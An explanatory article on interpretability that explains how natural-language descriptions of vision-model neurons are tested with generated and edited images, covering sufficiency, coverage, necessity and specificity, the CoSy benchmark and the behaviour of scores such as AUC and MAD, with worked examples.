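# Testing descriptions of vision neurons with generated and edited images

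## Units, descriptions and synthetic test images

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes something from it, such as the name of the main object. It has thousands of internal components, each of which produces a number that depends on the image. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, often examine these components one at a time and give each a short description, such as "dog" or "horizontal stripes". Each description is a hypothesis about what makes the component's number go up, so an image with a dog in it should raise the number of a component described as "dog". Text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written prompt, have made it easy to test such hypotheses on images generated for the purpose. A weakness of this test is that a component may respond differently to a generated dog than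 to a photographed one.

### What a unit computes

A unit is any single measurable component of a vision model, and is also called a neuron, filter, channel or feature in some papers. Its activation is the number it outputs for an image. How that number is computed depends on the model's architecture.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter applies the same weighted sum at every position, so its output, a channel, is a grid of numbers known as an activation map. The last block of ResNet-50, a much-studied classifier, has 2,048 channels, each with a map of 7 by 7 positions for an image of the usual size. To get one activation per image, researchers pool the map. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, take the average:

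activation = (1 / (w · h)) · Σ A(k, l)

Here w and h are the width and height of the map, and A(k, l) is the output at one position. Max pooling keeps only the largest output.

The choice of pooling can change how images rank. Suppose a small dog produces an output of 10 at four of the 49 positions and zero elsewhere, while a wide lawn produces an output of 1 at forty positions and zero elsewhere. Average pooling gives both photographs 40/49, or about 0.8. Max pooling gives the dog 10 and the lawn 1. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) reports a real example from a network trained to tie chosen directions to named concepts. In an early layer, the ten images that most activated the "bed" direction shared warm colours under average pooling, while those selected under max pooling seemed to share boundaries between colours.

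A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, 16 by 16 pixels in the common model ViT-B/16, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. An extra "class token" gathers information about the whole image. In each layer, the tokens exchange information through attention, then pass separately through a small feed-forward network. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a neuron as one intermediate dimension of that feed-forward network, which consists of one column of its first weight matrix followed by a nonlinear function. Their definition is for language models but also applies to vision transformers. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), for example, covers such units in layer 11 of a ViT-B/16, alongside average-pooled channels from the last block of ResNet-50. A transformer unit outputs one number per token, so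 researchers again have to pool these numbers or use only the one for the class token.

A unit can be a single neuron or a combination of neurons. A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons. Researchers therefore also study learned feature directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons that an auxiliary network (usually a sparse autoencoder) finds in a layer's activity. A direction can be tested like any other unit because it also yields a number for each image.

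The features that filters detect vary with depth. A filter in the first layer of a convolutional network covers only a few pixels, enough for an edge or a patch of colour. Later filters combine the outputs of earlier ones, so they cover more of the image. *Summit* (2019) gives the usual account, in which lower layers detect edges and textures and later layers detect parts and objects, such as faces. Most work on descriptions concentrates on late layers, where ordinary nouns might describe what a filter detects.

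### Where descriptions come from

Five automatic methods recur in the literature. All of them start from a unit's activations on a large set of photographs.

- MILAN, the method of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), takes the 15 images with the highest activation, marks the active regions, and searches for a phrase that people would probably use for those regions and would seldom use for other units.
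- CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, and picks the word whose scores across the photographs best match the unit's activations.
- INVERT, by Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, needs labelled photographs and picks the label, or logical combination such as "dog" OR "llama", that the unit best separates from everything else.
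- FALCON, by Kalibhat and colleagues (2023), crops the active regions of strongly activating images, finds captions that fit them, and strikes out concepts that also fit weakly activating images.
- Describe-and-Dissect, by Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, captions the strongest images, has a language model condense the captions into five candidate descriptions, generates ten new images for each, and chooses among the candidates mainly by how strongly those images activate the unit.

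Only Describe-and-Dissect includes a test on new images. The other methods return the description that best fits the photographs, and even the best fit can be poor. Oikarinen and Weng report that two evaluators compared CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units with the ten images that activated each unit most strongly. The average score was 0.655 on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1. In ResNet-50, the first layer scored highest, at 0.815, and a middle block lowest, at 0.55. Kopf and colleagues, who score descriptions on generated images, found instead that quality generally fell towards the lower layers of a smaller network, ResNet-18. The studies differ in several ways, but part of the disagreement may come from how they score descriptions. A text-to-image model has trouble drawing "white areas", which a person can easily check against photographs.

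### Why top-activating photographs leave the question open

Suppose a unit's 15 top-activating images (the images in a dataset on which its activation is highest) all show dogs, and a describer writes "dog". The dogs also have fur, most stand on grass, and several wear a leash. The unit might respond to dogs, to any of these other features, or only to some combination, and the same 15 images would still rank highest.

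Real units have produced this confusion. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes a unit that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without them. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "underwater" when the right answer was probably closer to "blue", and another "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes. Human annotators were also misled by "underwater", understandably, since they had the same sort of evidence and underwater scenes are blue in photographs.

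Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, give a case close to the running example. For one unit in a ViT-B/16, earlier methods produced coarse labels such as "Dog", while theirs produced "Short Dense Coat". They also show how generated images can separate two descriptions that the photographs support equally. For a unit in ResNet-18, the strongly activating photographs fit both "Small Round Beards" and "Curly Dense Coat". The activation rate, which measures how reliably images activate the unit, was 0.26 for images generated from the first phrase and 0.98 for images generated from the second. The second phrase is therefore a far better description, but this does not yet show that the unit detects fur rather than furry animals, since a picture of a curly coat may well show a dog.

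Unusual photographs, such as a hairless dog, a fur rug, a leash on a hook or an empty lawn, would help decide between "dog" and its rivals, but a dataset may contain few or none of them. Oikarinen and Weng tested an extreme case of this shortage by examining ResNet-50 with the photographs of CIFAR-100, a small dataset with no dogs or birds. They looked at output units, whose correct label is known because each stands for one class. Two units that detect herons had dolphins and dinosaurs among their top-activating images. Someone looking only at the top images could not have worked out the correct labels. CLIP-Dissect still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units, because it compares activations with CLIP's scores instead of captioning the pictures, but it missed more than 60% of each group.

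A unit's highest activations account for only a small part of what it does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. They then asked how much of a channel's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

| Images included, strongest first | Average share of the unit's total effect |
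|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.258% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.522% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 77.46% |

It is reasonable to look at the top 15 images first, because each matters on average about eight times as much as the average photograph, but together they account for less than 1% of the total effect. That total adds up absolute changes, so it includes a great many tiny effects. In the study, unit 136 in the last block responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so its top images would not suggest the word "dog". La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, make the same criticism of methods that describe a unit by a logical formula, because these methods fit the formula to the highest activations only.

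In the CLIP-Dissect experiments, descriptions matched the top 0.1% of images quite well, but images drawn from the top 1% and top 5% often showed something only loosely related. Oikarinen and Weng point out that the dataset does not contain many images of each high-level concept, which partly justifies relying on the top images. The validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes, or 0.1% each, so even a perfect detector of one class would have only images of other classes below its top 0.1%. This shortage would not explain loosely related images in the top 5% for a unit that detects dogs in general, because 118 breeds at 50 images each make up almost 12% of the set.

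### Generated, edited and rendered images

With synthetic images, an experimenter can create the case needed to test a description instead of hoping to find it. Photographs are still useful for suggesting what to test. In *AnyBottle* (2026), for example, an automated agent that labels learned features starts with the photographs that most strongly activate a feature, and can then generate and edit its own images.

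Most generated images come from diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing remains visible. A neural network learns to predict the added noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and, over a series of steps, subtracts part of the noise the network estimates, with a text prompt guiding each estimate. Coarse layout tends to appear before fine texture. Stable Diffusion, the model used in many of these studies, runs this process on a compressed version of the image and expands the result into pixels at the end. Bai and colleagues cite this as the reason it needs little computation.

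The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture, so one description can yield many test images. Kopf and colleagues generate 50 per description from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the concept. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) generate five and vary the camera angle and lighting in the prompt. For the dog unit, an experimenter could ask for a dog on a sofa, a cat on a leash and an empty lawn. The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out based on patterns in its training data, so if most captioned dogs stood on grass, many generated dogs will too. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's training data can still influence their test images.

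Editing starts from an existing image and changes one thing. In instruction-based editing, the experimenter gives a diffusion model a picture and a command such as "remove the leash", and the model produces a new version of the whole picture. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, give their agent, MAIA, a tool of this type, which can make images that no dataset would contain, such as a horse with antelope horns. In masked editing, the experimenter marks a region and the model repaints only that part, which protects the rest of the picture but requires a well-drawn mask. Both methods produce an image nearly identical to the original, so if activation drops, the removed object is the likely cause. For the dog unit, such a pair could separate the effect of the leash from that of the dog more cleanly than newly generated pictures,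 whose backgrounds differ.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also built artificial units whose rules they knew in advance, including one type that closely matches the running example. The unit "dog|leash" responds to a dog only when a leash is present. Its top-activating photographs would all show dogs on leashes, so the descriptions "dog", "leash" and "dog on a leash" would fit them equally well. Testing the unit on images of a dog alone and a leash alone shows that it needs both.

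Rendering gives the tightest control. The experimenter builds a scene from three-dimensional models and sets the position, material, lighting and camera as numbers, and a program computes the image from them. The experimenter can turn a rendered dog in ten-degree steps, and add or remove its leash at each step, while everything else in the scene stays in place. However, modelling the dog and the lawn is laborious, and the result often looks less like a photograph than a good diffusion image does. The images needed to test a description depend on whether the claim is one of sufficiency, necessity or specificity.

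### The difference from feature visualization

Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, is an older technique for making synthetic images for a unit. It starts with a noisy image and changes it step by step to raise the unit's activation, as *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes. At each step, the program usually computes which small change to each pixel would raise the activation, then applies those changes. Early versions often produced unrealistic swirls of texture and body parts that a person then had to interpret.

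A test image is generated from a description of a unit, and the unit's activation is then measured. A prompt for "a dog" produces a dog whether or not the unit responds to dogs, so the test can show that the description is wrong. Feature visualization searches for an image that activates the unit strongly. The resulting image can suggest a description but cannot contradict one in the same way. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, found no evidence that the technique helps people predict a unit's responses better than simple alternatives do.

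Some recent systems combine elements of both approaches. DiffExplainer and DEXTER, which Zaigrajew and colleagues discuss, keep the diffusion model but adjust its text prompt to raise the activation. LINE does this without access to the network's gradients, by having a language model propose new words based on earlier scores. The images look natural and come with a readable prompt, but the search selected them for high activation, so a fair test of the resulting description needs a new set of images.

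## Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

A researcher who describes a unit as "dog" may mean that dogs activate it, that dogs account for most of its strong activations, that it stops activating when the dog is removed from an image, or that nothing else activates it. A unit can meet one of these standards and fail another, so each must be tested with its own set of images.

| Criterion | Definition | Images that test it |
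|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Probability of high activation, given the concept | Images that show the concept, photographed or generated |
| Coverage | Probability of the concept, given high activation | Photographs that activate the unit strongly |
| Necessity | Fall in activation when the concept disappears from an activating image | Pairs of images, before and after an edit |
| Specificity | Probability of low activation, given no concept | Images without the concept, including near misses such as wolves |

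The probabilities depend on the cut-off for "high". *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) sets it separately for each unit so that only 0.5% of image positions exceed it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which studies language models, counts any activation above zero as high. A strict cut-off can give a good description low sufficiency. If 10% of photographs show dogs but only the top 0.5% of photographs count as high, even a perfect dog detector has a sufficiency of at most 5%.

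### One unit, three descriptions

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs. Of these, 300 show animals, including 100 that show dogs, and 10 of the dogs are poodles. The unit fires, meaning its activation passes the cut-off, on 95 of the dogs, including all 10 poodles, and on 5 other photographs. It fires on 97 of the 300 animal photographs.

| Description | Images that show it | Of these, firing | Sufficiency | Coverage | Specificity |
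|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10% | 90.9% |
| Dog | 100 | 95 | 95% | 95% | 99.4% |
| Animal | 300 | 97 | 32% | 97% | 99.6% |

"Dog" is the best description, but it does not rank first in any column. "Poodle" ranks first on sufficiency because it is too narrow, and "animal" ranks first on coverage and specificity because it is too broad.

Generating images from a description and checking whether they activate the unit measures sufficiency. Suppose the unit responds to dogs. A prompt for "animal" produces horses, birds and fish as well as dogs, and most of these images do not activate the unit, which shows that the description is too broad. A prompt for "poodle" produces only poodles, all of which activate the unit, so the description passes even though it misses 90% of what the unit responds to.

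People who rate top-activating images have the opposite bias. In the example, they would rate "animal" slightly above "dog", because "animal" fits 97 of the 100 photographs that make the neuron fire and "dog" fits 95. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that such ratings measure only coverage. Raters gave CLIP-Dissect's descriptions an average of 0.655, but this does not show whether images matching those descriptions would reliably activate the units.

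In a language model, generated text exposed a description that was too broad. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) examined a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but had the description "belt". The description did well on natural text that activated the feature, but new text generated from the word "belt" did not activate it. *FADE* scores text generated from a description separately from natural text and calls the score for generated text clarity.

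A low sufficiency score can also reflect a poor description of a unit that responds consistently. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) avoids this problem by testing features without a description. A language model receives 15 texts that activate a feature and writes 10 similar ones, and the score is the share of new texts that also activate the feature. In preliminary experiments, also giving the language model an automatically generated description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The descriptions apparently led the model to overlook something that the examples showed.

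### What the share of concept images changes

Coverage and specificity both concern activations outside the concept, and if one is perfect, so is the other. Below that point they can differ greatly. If s is sufficiency, q is specificity and p is the share of images that show the concept, then

coverage = s · p / (s · p + (1 − q) · (1 − p))

For the dog unit, p is 0.1 and coverage is 95%. If only one photograph in 1,000 showed a dog, and sufficiency and specificity stayed the same, coverage would fall to about 15%. Photographs without dogs would then be so much more common than photographs with dogs that even a low rate of false alarms would produce more activations than the dogs do.

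Generated images have no natural value of p, because the experimenter decides how many of them show dogs. Generated images alone are therefore not enough to calculate a unit's coverage on photographs.

Specificity can look high on randomly chosen photographs because most of them look nothing like a dog. A unit can stay inactive for 99.4% of the non-dog photographs and still respond to every wolf. Generated images of wolves, foxes, fur rugs and empty leashes make a harder test.

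Necessity is a causal claim, so high coverage alone does not establish it. If 90 of the 100 photographs that make a unit fire show grass, "grass" has 90% coverage, even if the unit responds only to the dogs standing on it. Paired edits can separate the effects of the grass and the dog by removing the grass from one copy of a photograph and the dog from another.

### Terms that change direction

Papers often report "precision" and "recall" instead, but some define the two terms the opposite way from others. Huang and colleagues treat a description as a prediction about when the unit fires, so their precision is sufficiency, the share of concept inputs that activate the unit, and their recall is coverage. Oikarinen and colleagues use the same convention but note that other researchers treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, which swaps the two. In the example, "animal" has a precision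 of 32% under one convention and 97% under the other.

"Purity" also has two meanings. Feldhus and Kopf call a description pure if it covers only things the unit responds to, which is sufficiency. Puri and colleagues say purity is high when the unit activates strongly only on the described concept, which is closer to coverage.

### Testing the scores themselves

A single score makes descriptions easy to rank, but it is useful only if it falls when a description becomes too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this requirement into two tests and applied them to 18 scores.

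Each test starts with a unit, its activations on a dataset, and labels marking which images show the correct concept. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with a probability of one half, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random images until there are about twice as many, to imitate a description that is too broad. Both tests leave the activations unchanged. Scores run from 0 to 1. To pass, a score must fall by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated ideal ones.

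The real units came from eight sets, six in vision models and two in language models. The table gives averages for the sufficiency and coverage scores, AUC, MAD, and the five scores that passed.

| Score | Noticed missing labels | Noticed extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Coverage | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
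| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |

F1 is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and coverage, so it is low if either is low. Intersection over union divides the number of images that both show the concept and activate the unit by the number that do either. It is 0.10 for "poodle", 0.32 for "animal" and 0.90 for "dog", the right description.

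AUC here is the probability that a concept image activates the unit more than a control image does. CoSy uses this form with generated images, and Oikarinen and colleagues call it "Inverse AUC". Their plain "AUC" reverses the roles of unit and concept, and it fails the extra-labels test instead. Their MAD is the difference between the two means, without division by the controls' standard deviation. Dividing by it would not change how several descriptions of one unit rank if they all share one set of controls.

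AUC and MAD fail mainly on rare concepts, and for AUC the size of the effect is easy to derive. Take an ideal unit that fires on exactly the images that show its concept, which make up a share p of the dataset. With correct labels, AUC is 1. Deleting half of the labels moves those images into the control group, where they tie with the remaining concept images, and each tie counts as half a win. The loss is therefore half of their share of the controls:

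loss in AUC = p / (4 − 2p)

The loss in AUC is 0.026 at p = 0.1 but only 0.00025 at p = 0.001, the share of a single class in ImageNet's validation set. F1 falls by a third at any p. With 50 generated images per description, one image that fails to activate the unit can lower AUC by 0.02, so a difference of 0.00025 would be too small to detect.

Deleting labels at random may be a crude imitation of describing dogs as poodles, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the missing-labels test with real subclasses from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. AUC detected the narrowing for 54% of units, compared with 52% under random deletion, and MAD detected it for 52%, compared with 58%. The cut-off of 0.001 affects the results more. For the output units of one vision transformer, AUC detected missing labels in 21% of cases at that cut-off and in 78% at 0.0001. So AUC often moves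 in the right direction, but by too little to be useful.

Another experiment used units whose correct description is known, mostly output units, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct pairs of unit and description above incorrect ones. On average, correlation reached 0.88, AUC 0.76 and MAD 0.70, where 1 is perfect. For one transformer, the researchers first tested the units for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then added units and descriptions for broader categories, such as a parent class that covers several breeds. MAD fell from 0.999 to 0.19 and AUC from 0.94 to 0.81, while correlation fell only from 1.00 to 0.94. MAD probably fell so far because a unit for a broad category also fires on each of its subclasses, so descriptions that are too narrow can score as well as the correct one.

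Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that neither AUC nor MAD should be relied on alone, but they see a reason to use them with generated images. The control photographs in such a test usually include some unlabelled examples of the concept, and a score that was highly sensitive to missing labels would penalise a correct description because of them. AUC and MAD tolerate missing labels, which is also why the description "poodle" passes.

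Their preferred remedy is to measure sufficiency on generated images and coverage on photographs, then combine the two. Another remedy is to have a model label every image, generated or not, instead of treating the prompt as the label. They also tried the harmonic mean of the two forms of AUC. It passed on ideal units but detected missing labels for only 89% of units in a late layer of ResNet-50, just short of the threshold.

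Scores that need labels for the whole dataset are expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, that having three people label every image for one description of one unit would cost about $600. Human error is also a bigger problem for rare concepts. Their raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so for a class with 50 images among 50,000, a single rater would wrongly mark about 6,500 others. They therefore use a cheap image-text model to guess where the concept appears, show people mainly the images that matter most to the correlation, and correct for the uneven sampling. Together with a better way of combining ratings, this cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

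### Responding to a concept and using it

Huang and colleagues had already combined generated and natural examples in 2023, for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. An earlier project had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 of these neurons. Each description had a confidence score, which measured how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 descriptions from the top 0.6%, which scored at least 0.8.

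Their observational mode tests whether a neuron activates on all text that fits its description and no other text. For the "all" part, another language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. For the "no other" part, the researchers searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had the model judge whether they fit the description. Sufficiency averaged 0.64 and coverage 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday.

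The confidence scores had missed these errors because GPT-4 made its predictions on ten passages per neuron, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but five random passages will almost never contain "2001", so the score can be perfect. Examples made from the description would reveal the error. Puri and colleagues found a related problem in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the 10% of features with the best prediction scores had only slightly higher clarity than the rest, and lower purity.

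Huang and colleagues' intervention mode tests whether the model uses the concept that the neuron appears to represent. It works by swapping activations between two inputs:

1. Choose a task that the model always gets right and that depends on the concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is".
2. Run the model on a second input, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run the first input again with the neuron set to the recorded value.
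4. Check whether the answer changes from 2024 to 2001, as it should if the neuron carries the year.

The researchers applied this to groups of neurons with similar descriptions. On most tasks, changing neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions altered the answers no more often than changing neurons chosen at random. Changing neurons whose activations tracked the concept had much larger effects, but it took hundreds of them, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. These results could mean that the descriptions were poor, that single neurons matter little, or both. The larger effects of the activation-based groups suggest that the descriptions were at least part of the problem.

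Tests with synthetic images are observational because they don't change the network. Even a necessity test, which changes the image, measures only what activates the unit. A unit could pass every image test for "dog" and have no noticeable effect on whether the network labels an image "dog". Measuring that effect requires changing the unit and observing the output, as Oikarinen and Weng did when they set channels of ResNet-50 to zero.

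Vague wording is also a problem for both modes. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" means all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza. Experimenters have to settle such questions before they run an image test. If a unit's description is "things related to dogs", the score will depend on whether the experimenter counts a kennel as a positive example or as a near miss.

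### Units that respond to combinations

The four criteria are easiest to apply when a unit responds to one concept. Many units respond to either of two concepts, or to one only in the presence or absence of another. Writing A and B for the concepts, 1 for firing and 0 for silence, the possibilities look like this:

| Image shows | "A" | "A or B" | "A only with B" | "A but not B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
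| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a unit responds to dogs or cars. Every generated dog activates it, so "dog" has perfect sufficiency, and only coverage reveals that the description may be incomplete. The result of a necessity test depends on what else is in the photograph. Removing a dog from an empty beach stops the unit responding, but removing one from a car park does not, because the cars still activate it. An experimenter who edits only pictures of dogs without cars would conclude that a dog is necessary to activate the unit.

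The artificial "dog|leash" unit of Rott Shaham and colleagues responds only when an image contains both a dog and a leash, and its test results can mislead in a different way. If 60% of generated dogs wear a leash, "dog" has a sufficiency of 60%, and the unit looks like an unreliable dog detector. If nearly all of them do, "dog" passes the sufficiency test. Removing either the dog or the leash silences the unit, so both "dog" and "leash" pass a necessity test, although neither is enough alone. Identifying the rule requires images of all four kinds in the table.

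Even four images can mislead if the experimenter checks only whether the unit fires. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes units as weighted sums, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". That unit outputs 3 for a dog, 2 for a cat and 5 for both. With a cut-off of 1 it appears to detect "dog or cat", with a cut-off of 2.5 it appears to detect dogs, and with a cut-off of 4 it seems to fire only when both animals are present. Comparing the sizes of the activations avoids this problem. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* compared methods for describing vision units and found that weighted sums did best overall.

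Real units show all these patterns, at least approximately. Mu and Andreas took 512 units from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, and searched for the logical formula that best matched where each one fired. One unit matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". For another, the best single word was "bullring", but longer formulas showed that it responded to most kinds of sports field except football fields. Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average intersection over union from 0.059 to 0.099, a large relative gain but still a loose match.

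A unit whose formula contains "or" may still respond to a single concept. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged 31% to be polysemantic, but other units had formulas whose terms only appeared unrelated. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" matched a unit that seemed to detect vertical rails, a concept missing from the labelled dataset. Generated images of garden fences could test this reading, because fences have vertical rails but are not in the formula. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) addresses the shortage of labels by having models mark the concepts in each image, so that a user can add new ones.

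The search for a formula can also miss the best one. There are too many combinations to try them all, so most methods build formulas step by step and keep only the best few at each stage. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula under the usual restrictions. They found that 10–40% of earlier results were not the best available when concepts overlapped in the images. Some of a unit's apparently odd behaviour may therefore come from the search.

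Most describers produce a single phrase, which is either too narrow or too broad for a polysemantic unit. For a unit that responds to dogs and llamas, "dog" has low coverage, and "animal" has low sufficiency. Work on language models suggests that describers tend to produce the broad phrase. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that automatic descriptions are often too broad, and *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes this to giving each neuron only one description. *NeuronScope* splits descriptions into separate parts and refines them using the neuron's activations. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) also gives each feature several descriptions, and found that a neuron earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic" responds to a wide range of concepts.

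When a description lists alternatives, such as "a dog or a llama", it is safer to generate images for each one separately, because a combined prompt might produce either animal, both, or a cross between them. A photograph should count towards coverage if it fits any of the alternatives, but every alternative has to pass the sufficiency test. Otherwise a describer could raise coverage just by adding more animals to the list.

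## Scoring a description on images generated from it

CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, is a benchmark built on the sufficiency test. Kopf and colleagues designed it to compare describers that produce different kinds of output, such as class labels, logical formulas and free phrases. It needs only the text of a description and the unit's activations, so it works for any vision model and any layer.

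### From a description to two scores

CoSy has three steps:

1. Put the description into a prompt template and generate 50 images with a text-to-image model.
2. Run these images and a set of control photographs through the vision model, and record the unit's activation for each, averaged over positions if the unit has a map.
3. Compare the two sets of activations using AUC and MAD.

The controls are usually the validation photographs of the dataset that the model learned from. For an ImageNet model, that means 50,000 photographs.

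If a stands for an activation on a control photograph and b for one on a generated image, and there are n controls and m generated images, the scores are

AUC = (number of pairs in which a < b) / (n · m)

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / (standard deviation of a)

Suppose a dog unit's activations on five control photographs are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation (dividing by n − 1) is 1. An experimenter tests five descriptions, generating four images from each.

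| Description | Activations on generated images | Mean | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Sofa | 1, 1, 2, 16 | 5 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Pet | 2.5, 3.5, 4, 6 | 4 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Dog | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Poodle | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 1.00 | 6 |

For "pet" there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The image with an activation of 2.5 scores higher than three of the controls, and the other three images score higher than all five, so the AUC is 18/20.

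AUC saturates once every generated image activates the unit more than every control image, so it cannot separate "dog" from "poodle" even though MAD is twice as high for one as for the other. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that AUC often saturates in practice, and chose the mean activation as the score that LINE is designed to raise. MAD would have ranked the descriptions of any one unit in the same order, because it is that mean minus one constant, divided by another.

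Both scores can be high for a description that is too narrow, so a higher MAD does not make "poodle" the better description. MAD is also sensitive to outliers. If one of the four generated sofas is covered in poodles, "sofa" can get the same MAD as "dog". AUC counts that image the same as any other image that activates the neuron more than all the controls do.

The low AUC for "lawn" comes from ties. Kopf and colleagues count a pair only if the generated image has a strictly higher activation than the control, whereas the standard formula, which Oikarinen and colleagues use, counts a tie as half. With the standard formula, "lawn" would score 0.5, the proper value for a description unrelated to the unit. Exact ties are rare for most units in late layers, but a sparse feature may output zero for nearly every image. If it output zero for all the generated images and all the controls, the strict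 formula would give an AUC of 0, as if the controls always activated the feature more strongly.

MAD is hard to compare between units, too. Take an ideal unit that outputs 1 for every image of its concept, generated or photographed, and 0 for everything else. If a share p of the controls show the concept, their mean is p and their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so

MAD = √((1 − p) / p)

For a perfect description, this score is 3 if the concept appears in 10% of the controls and about 32 if it appears in 0.1%. An average over many units would therefore give the rarer concept about ten times as much weight.

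### Choosing the images

Kopf and colleagues chose their prompt template by measuring how closely generated images resembled photographs of the same concept. They generated 50 images for each of 50 ImageNet classes with five templates and two generators, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade, then compared them with real photographs in CLIP's internal representation, where 1 means identical. They repeated the comparison for Places365, a dataset of scenes. The results for Stable Diffusion XL were:

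| Template | Similarity, ImageNet | Similarity, Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| "a [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| "a painting of [concept]" | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| "photo of [concept]" | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| "realistic photo of [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" | 0.72 | 0.63 |

They therefore use the close-up template for models trained on objects and the plain "photo of" for models trained on scenes. This makes intuitive sense, since a close-up of a kitchen may show only a kettle, but the evidence for it is thin. Each template won by only 0.01, while the standard deviation across classes was 0.08 or 0.09. On a second measure of distance, "photo of" did slightly better for ImageNet as well. The only clear result is that paintings are a poor choice.

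The close-up template also makes the images more alike. The average similarity between two generated images of the same ImageNet class was 0.89 with the close-up template and 0.84 with "photo of". Fifty images of dogs that all fill the frame give little evidence of how the unit responds to a small dog at the edge of a picture. Stable Cascade's images were even more alike, at 0.94 for close-ups, and slightly less like the photographs, so Kopf and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion XL.

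Variety among the generated images matters most when a description is too broad. The test can show that "animal" is too broad for a dog unit only if the generator draws many kinds of animal. Kopf and colleagues generated 50 images each for the classes "ladybug" and "pug" and for every broader term above them in WordNet, up to "entity". They found no link between the breadth of a term and the similarity of its images. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two starting classes, but it suggests that a broad term does not reliably produce varied images.

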